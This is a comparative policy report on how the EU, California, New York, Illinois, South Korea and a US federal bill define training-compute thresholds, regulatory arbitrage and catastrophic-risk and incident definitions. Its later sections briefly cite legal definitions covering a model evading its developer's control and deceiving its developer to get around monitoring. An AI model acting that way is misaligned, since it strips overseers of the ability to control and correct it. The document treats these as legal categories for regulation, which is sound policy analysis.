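# Regulatory Arbitrage When Jurisdictions Define the Same AI Risk Metric Differently

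## How a difference in definitions becomes a choice for the developer

Several laws on advanced AI use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models they cover, but the European Union and California set different thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to be a "model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26. A developer whose new model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. California would not require the developer to publish a transparency report on the model or to report incidents involving it.

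The model is invented, but it is close to a real one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's research centre.

A model has the same abilities and dangers in Brussels as in Sacramento, but the laws differ. A developer that notices the difference can plan around it. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a more lenient rule applies while its substance and risk stay much the same.

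### What training compute is

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To train it, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Almost all of this is multiplication and addition. One such step, on numbers with a decimal point, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

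Nobody tallies the operations one by one. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate the total. The simpler one works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to compute the correction. If the invented model has 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3 × 10^25 operations.

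The other estimate works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the top speed of one chip, and U is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. For example, 16,000 chips that each have a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% of it need about 54 days to reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates across 23 cases involving real models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times, with a wide spread. They also point out that no standard measurement method works across different model designs and ways of training.

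Regulators put up with this because compute has advantages that are hard to find in other metrics. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it against chips and electricity, and over the past decade it has risen with model capabilities. The link between compute and capabilities is weakening, though. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. It therefore matters more which of those later stages are included in the compute count.

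### The parts of a metric definition

The number in a statute is the most visible part of a metric's definition, but the definition also covers every step of the measurement. Two laws can use the same name for metrics that differ at any of those steps. The table compares training compute with a hypothetical test of how often a model gets things wrong.

| Part of the definition | Training compute | Failure rate on a test |
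|---|---|---|
| What is counted | The training run alone, or also the making of artificial training data | Any error, or only harmful errors |
| Denominator | None, since it is a total | All questions, or only the ones the model tried to answer |
| Time window | Up to release, or with later fine-tuning added | The week of launch, or a year of use |
| Conditions of measurement | A forecast before training, or logs afterwards | One attempt per question or many, safeguards on or off |
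| Who measures | The developer, or an outside body | The developer, or an outside body |
| Threshold | 10^25 or 10^26 | For example, 8% |

A model's failure rate depends on the denominator, the number that its failures are divided by. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, declines to answer 500 and gets 50 of the rest wrong. Its failure rate can correctly be reported as 5% of all questions or 10% of attempted answers. If a law covers models with failure rates above 8%, this model is exempt under the first definition and covered under the second.

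Two jurisdictions could therefore set the same threshold and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it. If California and the EU both chose 10^26 operations, a developer would still have to check in each place whether the computation used to generate its synthetic training data counts toward the total.

### Arbitrage, fraud and ordinary compliance

Scholars of finance and tax law have studied regulatory arbitrage the longest. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as exploiting a mismatch between a deal's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, separates arbitrage between jurisdictions from arbitrage between legal categories, which can happen within one country when a firm gets the same result under a different label.

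Suppose a developer expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train its next model, slightly above the EU threshold. Reporting 0.9 × 10^25 anyway would be fraud, because the number is false. Carrying out the evaluations and adding the safeguards, or training a weaker model instead, would be ordinary compliance and would reduce the risk. Arbitrage would mean rearranging the work so that 0.9 × 10^25 is a true figure under the definition, while the resulting model is about as capable and dangerous as the one originally planned.

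A developer can be exempt without engaging in arbitrage. The California legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, so a developer that builds the model it always meant to build, and happens to fall below 10^26, isn't exploiting the threshold. Cauble (2017) goes further in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, concluding that inconsistency between two regimes is not necessarily a problem in itself. That seems right for the difference between the EU and California on its own, but the difference becomes a problem when developers change what they build, or how they count compute, to take advantage of it.

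The line between regulatory arbitrage and illegal conduct is also less sharp than textbook definitions suggest. Pollman notes that the literature uses the word "avoision" for conduct that might be lawful avoidance or unlawful evasion. Partnoy wants scholars to stop describing regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal" and to ask what the people involved intended, and whether they reasonably believed that they deserved the favourable treatment. He also explains why the practice persists. In ordinary financial arbitrage, traders buy where something is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. When the gap comes from regulation, trading doesn't close it, so it lasts until somebody changes the rule.

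### Five routes

The most direct way for a developer to exploit a difference between jurisdictions is to move the product or keep it out of the stricter one. Pollman recounts that before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, under looser privacy law, took over the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office. A developer could likewise sell the invented model in the United States but not in Europe. Whether that counts as arbitrage depends on the kind of risk. Keeping a model out of Europe protects Europeans from its bad advice, but someone on another continent can still use it to launch a cyberattack against them.

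Some firms stay in the market but choose which authority oversees them. Pollman borrows the example of a company that would run best with a Delaware charter but incorporates in Bermuda to save on taxes. Frontier AI developers have little room to do this, at least in the EU, because every provider of a model with systemic risk notifies the Commission directly and so can't look for a lenient national regulator.

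Firms can also redesign a product until it falls outside the category. According to the economist John Kay, credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower fails to repay, were initially meant to exploit the difference between the regulation of banks and of insurers. An AI developer could try something similar with distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent". Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the parent need not count towards the student. So a developer might spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP on a parent that it keeps in-house and release a student that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the threshold. However, the developer does have to count the compute the parent uses to produce private training data for the student, and the Act lets the authorities classify a model as a systemic risk based on its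 capabilities, whatever its compute. And if the student is much weaker than the parent, the developer has simply built a less risky product. Erben and colleagues still expect pressure in this direction. They warn that each definition regulators settle on creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat the purpose of the count.

A developer may not need to change its product if the rule gives it leeway in how to count. The Commission lets providers use any estimation method, as long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Suppose a model's true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, and the developer gets 0.9 × 10^25 when it estimates from the model's design and 1.26 × 10^25 when it estimates from the hardware. The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the average difference in the comparison by Erben and colleagues. Both are within the margin, but only the second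 puts the model over the EU threshold. Only the best-judgement requirement stops the developer from choosing the estimate it prefers, and an outsider would find it hard to prove bad faith.

The list of exclusions also gives developers room to lower their count. Providers have to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data if they keep the data private, but they may leave it out if the data is publicly accessible. Read literally, this rule would let a developer take 2 × 10^24 FLOP off its total by putting a dataset online. However, the Commission also has a general rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and an official could use it against a developer that published data to lower its count. These options help only models near the threshold. The model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to lose two thirds of its count, and differences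 in method are far smaller than that.

A developer's last option is to lobby for a change in the definition. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, the sponsors of SB 53 narrowed the bill in response to opposition as it moved through the legislature. They raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed a requirement for independent audits. In Europe, the argument has been about the measure itself. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, supports using compute rather than the quantity of data for now, and calls for an alternative based on capabilities.

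Calling all of this arbitrage would be unfair, since people who want a better rule also lobby. Erben and colleagues, who were advising the Commission, recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 because the present one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. If the Commission did adopt 10^26, the presumption would no longer apply to the invented model, even if its developer did nothing.

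### Ways to close the gap

Convergence means that jurisdictions adopt the same full metric definition, so that a model gets the same number and the same legal answer in each. California's SB 53 takes a step towards this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's main definitions, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

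Under mutual recognition, each jurisdiction keeps its own rules but accepts the other's measurements, approvals or compliance. This spares developers duplicate work, but the definitions still differ, so a developer may be able to have its model measured under the more lenient definition and use the result in both jurisdictions.

Equivalence is a decision by one jurisdiction that another's rules are close enough to stand in for its own, and it can be one-sided. For instance, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rules, and does so, also complies with California law.

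According to Pollman, most of the literature on regulatory arbitrage treats harmonised rules as the natural cure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, favour harmonisation for the more practical reason that many separate rules burden developers. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, is more doubtful, arguing that countries with similar interests may form clubs around common rules, but that governments are also competing over AI, which makes common rules harder to agree on.

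AI regulation is too new to provide much evidence on any of this. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with fines possible only from August 2026, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Banking and vehicle testing offer better evidence, with decades of data on firms that faced different definitions of the same measure. Some rules have required banks to report their leverage (roughly, how much they own for each unit of their own capital) on a single day, and others as an average. Carmakers have had to meet emissions limits in a laboratory while their customers drove on roads. The carmakers may be the closer parallel for training compute. A bank can shrink its balance sheet for one day and then let it grow back, but a developer can't reduce the compute already used to train a finished model. It has to plan around the definition before training begins,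 as an engineer designs an engine with the test in mind.

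## Legal texts compared: how much training compute brings a model under the law

The EU, California and South Korea have laws in force that use training compute to decide which AI models carry special duties, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, while the other four use 10^26. A developer planning a training run around these thresholds also has to know which operations count, whether another company's operations count as its own, and what happens if it crosses a threshold. The laws that share the 10^26 threshold differ on some of these points.

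### The laws and their status

The three state laws use nearly the same words. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025. An amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopted California's definitions of covered models and developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also adopted them, and the state's governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Many of its duties begin only in 2028, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

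South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The science ministry put the compute threshold in the decree that implements the Act, as the law firm Cooley explains in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

The United States also has a federal bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned one part of their earlier broad draft, the Great American AI Act, into this bill in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees on 23 July, with no later step as of September.

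If Congress passed the bill, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets.

| Law | Threshold | Operations counted | Revenue test | Territorial hook | Exemptions | Who may change the figure |
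|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | All compute that contributes to capabilities, including private synthetic data | None | Placing the model on the EU market | Provider may rebut the presumption | The Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | None in the definitions | None in the definitions | The legislature, on yearly advice |
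| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | As California | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Academic research at New York colleges; the Empire AI research consortium | The legislature, on yearly advice from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | Disclosure duty for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state | None for universities | The legislature, on yearly advice from 2029 |
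| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | Cumulative training compute | None for coverage | Conduct abroad that affects the Korean market | Models that fail the other conditions | The government, by decree |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | Interstate or foreign commerce | None in the definitions | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

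### What crossing the threshold does

In the EU, crossing 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk that the provider can contest. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines make this argument hard to win. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while officials consider the case, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. It must base its case on the model itself, usually by showing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

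The Commission judges whether a model's capabilities are "high-impact" by comparing it with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. It considers both the model's benchmark scores and how far its training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A developer that releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, when much stronger models are on sale, may therefore have a respectable case for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

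The state laws have no equivalent of either procedure. Whether a foundation model counts as a frontier model depends only on whether it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities.

South Korea treats compute as one of several conditions, all of which a model must meet, according to *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an overview by another law firm, ZwillGen. A second condition is that the model uses state-of-the-art technology. A third, as the US International Trade Administration describes it, is a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A model of an old design trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore be a frontier model in California but exempt in Korea. Asia News Network reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Korean rule reaches only "a very limited set of advanced models".

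High compute is normally enough to bring a model under the EU rules, but a model can also come under them without it. In the three states, the law covers a general-purpose model if, and only if, it exceeds the compute threshold. In Korea, a model must exceed the threshold to be covered, but exceeding it isn't enough on its own. A developer can therefore avoid California's law entirely by keeping a model just below 10^26, provided the count is right, whereas a model kept just below 10^25 in the EU can still be designated.

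### How the European Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will base enforcement on its own reading.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold, which decides whether a model is general-purpose. A model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The European Commission raised the number because the examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of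 the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

That threshold is only indicative. The Commission's eight reference models, most with between one and four billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the threshold and can generate text, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well.

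The Commission defines training compute differently at each threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, a provider counts only the operations that directly contribute to changing the model's parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which includes generating private synthetic data. Suppose a small model takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and generating its private synthetic data takes another 4 × 10^22. The provider counts only the 8 × 10^22, so the model is below the lower threshold. If both quantities were a hundred times larger, the provider would count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, and the model would be above the higher threshold.

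The cumulative count includes compute used to generate data that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, since the developer needed all of them to find the ten. If the developer merges several existing models by combining their parameters, the compute used to train those parameters counts too.

Providers may leave out compute spent on safety testing, on training separate models that score the main model's answers, and on research that helps only through what people learn from it. The Commission's examples of such research include a failed experiment in generating synthetic data whose results the provider discards. But providers must count compute spent generating samples that they later reject. Suppose a provider generates ten large batches of data and trains on one. It can leave out the compute for the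 other nine if they were failed experiments, but must include it if they were rejected samples. The provider's own records may be the only evidence of which they were.

The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, as development of one model. This includes work done after release and work the provider hires somebody else to do. A developer that releases a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 to improve it a year later reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and has to notify the Commission. Starting a new pre-training run restarts the count but is expensive, and renaming the improved version has no effect on it.

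In its guidelines, the Commission asks providers to keep monitoring compute throughout a model's life. A provider might contest this, because the recital in the Act that explains cumulative compute refers to activities meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment". The guidelines fit the purpose of the rule better, since a model can become just as dangerous after release as before it.

### How the American states count

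California gives no comparable list. SB 53 requires a developer to count the compute used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that it applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

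The definition does not mention synthetic data generation. In *California's SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, likewise describes the total as compute from initial training and from later fine-tuning or modifications. But the statute introduces its list with "include", so the list need not be complete. The words before the list refer to a model "trained using a quantity of computing power", and an official could reasonably argue that making the training data is part of training. A developer could just as reasonably answer that the legislature named reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and would have named synthetic data too if it had wanted to count it.

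California's definition also lacks the Commission's exclusions and its 30% margin of error. The EU leaves out the compute used to train a scoring model for reinforcement learning, while California's definition does not specify whether to count it. The California count may therefore be narrower than the EU's on synthetic data but wider elsewhere.

The three states count both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU statute counts only floating-point ones. This makes little difference as long as developers train with floating-point arithmetic. A developer that trained mainly with integers could argue that those operations don't count under the EU statute, an argument it couldn't make in California. But that argument would conflict with the Commission's general rule that providers should account for all compute contributing to the model's capabilities.

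New York and Illinois copied California's wording on how to count training compute, so their texts share its uncertainty. The New York State Senate bill, however, gives a new office in the state's financial regulator a general power to write implementing rules, which it could plausibly use to decide whether synthetic data counts. That decision would not bind California or Illinois, so the same wording could produce different totals in different states.

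The U.S. House of Representatives bill changes one term. Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it counts any other "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a new feature. Such changes may take almost no compute, so the definition is odd in a count of operations, though it makes sense for deciding when a developer must assess a model again. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to work out criteria.

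### A model near 10^26

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. It uses another 3 × 10^25 to generate training data with an existing model, and it keeps that data private.

Without synthetic data: 7 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 = 8 × 10^25

With synthetic data: 8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

This model is a frontier model under the wider reading of SB 53 and exempt under the narrower one. In the EU it is far above the 10^25 threshold on either count, so the choice affects only the number in the notification. The developer could truthfully give the Commission a figure of 1.1 × 10^26 and treat the model as exempt in California.

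With the same mix of work, counting the compute used for synthetic data changes whether a model is covered only if its full total is between 1 × 10^26 and about 1.38 × 10^26 operations. Above that range, the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold even without synthetic data. If half of a developer's compute went into synthetic data, the range would extend to 2 × 10^26.

Developers also have some choice over how to describe their training. Suppose a model writes many solutions to mathematical problems, a program checks them, and the developer trains the model on the correct ones. A single round looks like synthetic data generation followed by fine-tuning, but many rounds, with the model improving between them, are close to reinforcement learning. The Commission's rules count the generation of private data either way. California's list includes reinforcement learning but not synthetic data generation,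 so a developer near the threshold would have a reason to describe the work as synthetic data generation. It would have less reason to change the training itself, because a worse model would probably cost it more than a transparency report.

### A model that changes hands

More than one company may contribute to a model. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters. Company B, which has no connection with A, trains it further with another 4 × 10^25 operations and sells the result. The two companies' combined total is 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

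In the EU, A's model exceeds 10^25, so A has the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. B used 44% as much as A, so it becomes a provider. Because the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that B's version does too, and B must notify the Commission. If B had used 2 × 10^25, or 22% as much as A, it would not have counted as a provider.

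The rule is relative because a given amount of additional training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would catch trivial changes to large models and miss thorough changes to small ones. If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10^24. B would have good reason to find out A's total, because this substitute is about a ninth of the figure B would use if A had published it.

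The rule can miss important modifications that use little compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), by lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge, reports that they have seen institutions materially change the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls it mainly forward-looking.

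There may also be a gap just below the EU threshold. If company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold. But B isn't the provider under the indicative test, because it used less than a third of A's compute. A's own model was below the threshold, so on a literal reading nobody has to notify the Commission, although it could still designate the model or decide that B had changed it significantly. Two companies couldn't safely arrange this, because work that B does on A's behalf counts as A's.

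In the first example, California's SB 53 doesn't cover A, which used 9 × 10^25 operations. B's version is a frontier model, because its total includes the original run. But SB 53 puts the duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the specification, and B used only 4 × 10^25. Read literally, the law covers the model but gives nobody duties. A court could avoid this, and may well do so, by crediting B with A's compute, since the specification includes the original run. The New York text has the same problem.

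The Illinois General Assembly defined the developer more simply, as a person who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the specification, regardless of how much that person used. This wording makes it easier to cover B. One draft would have explicitly released the original developer from responsibility for an unaffiliated company's modified version, and would have covered the modifier if it met the definition itself. The enacted text lacks that passage.

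SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. This threshold is easier to apply than a fraction of another developer's total, but it would not have covered B's model, because A's model was never covered.

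After distillation, the parent model that the developer keeps may come under the law in its own right, even where its training compute doesn't count towards the student. The European Commission considers a model to be on the EU market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A parent that a developer uses only to produce students for sale could fit that description. In California, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if the developer never releases it, and a large developer has to assess the catastrophic risks of using it internally.

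### Revenue, territory and the power to change the threshold

Under the state laws, a developer's revenue affects its duties but not whether its model is covered. Any frontier developer has to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The EU has no revenue test for classifying a model.

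New York changed its approach. The original RAISE Act covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The March amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A serious drawback of a cost test, which a revenue test avoids, is that a model of the same size can fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper.

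Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though, particularly for a company that has raised a lot of money and sold little. The FRONTIER Act tries to address this by also counting AI-related development spending over 36 months. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. It would count as "very large", and would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that tying coverage to research and development spending spares smaller innovators (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

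The two tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up with a frontier model, $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. An established company that earned $600 million last year and spent $400 million on AI over three years would be large in California but not under the bill. The tests also use different periods. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't become large in California until January 2028, whereas the federal test would be applied at the start of every month to the previous three years.

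Moving offices or data centres would do little to help a developer avoid most of these laws. New York's Act applies to models that a developer builds, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a company that trains in Texas and serves customers in Manhattan is still covered. The EU rules apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding the EU from its distribution, but another company that builds the model into a product and sells it there then becomes the provider.

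Korea's decree extends to conduct abroad that affects its domestic market, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which covers the draft version. Some foreign companies must also appoint a Korean representative. In the draft described by Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the thresholds were total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million average daily users in Korea. These thresholds determine which companies must give the Korean authorities a local contact and don't affect whether a model is classed as high-performance.

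The laws also differ in how easily the threshold can be updated as the technology changes. The European Commission can adjust the 10^25 figure, and add other benchmarks, through a delegated act, which is a form of secondary legislation. California's legislature kept that power for itself. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. The final law only requires the Department of Technology to make recommendations.

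The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware when setting a threshold. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but under this bill only Congress could lower it.

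### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

Efficiency gains are a large part of the critics' case. If developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a new model with the same abilities as a covered one would be exempt in California. Training clusters are also growing. The 16,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would take about six months to reach 10^26, while a cluster of 100,000 such chips would take 29 days. More and more developers can therefore cross a fixed threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. Experts advising the Commission think this has already happened at 10^25.

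These laws all count only training compute, so they also miss what a developer does with a finished model. Reasoning systems can use more computation on each question, for example by working through a long chain of steps or trying many solutions and choosing the best. A model has the same training compute whether it works on a question for a second or a day, though it may be far more capable with the extra time. Distillation and light fine-tuning add to the problem, since both can produce a strong model with little training compute of its own.

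The Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it because it is easy to estimate in advance and combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number. California's SB 53 similarly requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can determine their status in advance, how complicated that is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test would do worse on all three criteria, because nobody can run it before the model exists and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

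Defenders of compute thresholds also argue that compute is only a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. This is a good defense of the EU's threshold, because a provider can show that an old or weak model doesn't belong in the category, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that used little compute. These procedures are slow, however, and depend on officials noticing the right models.

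The reply is much weaker for the American states. Their laws require large developers to assess the capabilities of frontier models, but only once a model is over the compute threshold, and they have no way to cover a model below it. Korea's additional conditions can't add such a model either, because they only exclude models that already meet the compute threshold.

In its findings, California's legislature accepted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. For now, the state encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

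## Legal texts compared: which harms, capabilities and incidents count

Training compute mostly determines which models a law covers, but the developer's duties then depend on how the law defines harm. A developer that sells a frontier model in California and the EU must address "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" under California law, and "systemic risk" and "serious incidents" under EU law. Although the terms sound similar, an incident can fall under one law and not the other.

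### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

In SB 53, the State of California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
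- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share values doesn't count as property damage, so an AI system could reduce them by $50 billion without reaching the billion-dollar threshold.

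New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois statute repeat this definition almost word for word. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the three states' "substantially harmonized" laws amount to a de facto national standard. That description fits their definitions of harm well, but their deadlines less well.

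The European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of the AI Act's definitions, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The definition contains no casualty figure, dollar figure or list of acts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

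The American list omits manipulation, but its exclusion of some human-supervised attacks may matter more. Suppose a criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid, and 60 people die. The death toll exceeds the American threshold, but on a literal reading the risk was not catastrophic, because a human supervised the attack, the model built no weapon of the listed kinds, and it never escaped anyone's control. The risk would have been catastrophic if the criminal had left the model to work alone. A developer assessing its model under the EU Code has to consider both cases.

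### What counts as an incident

The three states also define a critical safety incident the same way. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Theft of a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), or unauthorised access to them, counts only if death or bodily injury results. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even if nobody gets hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

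California defines "critical safety incident" a second time in Labor Code section 1107, which SB 53 added to protect whistleblowers. This definition covers any foundation model and also counts thefts of weights that lead to property damage. If thieves used stolen weights to do $40 million of property damage and injured nobody, this would be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code, but the developer would have no duty to report it. Illinois uses one definition for both incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

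The EU's threshold is much lower. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

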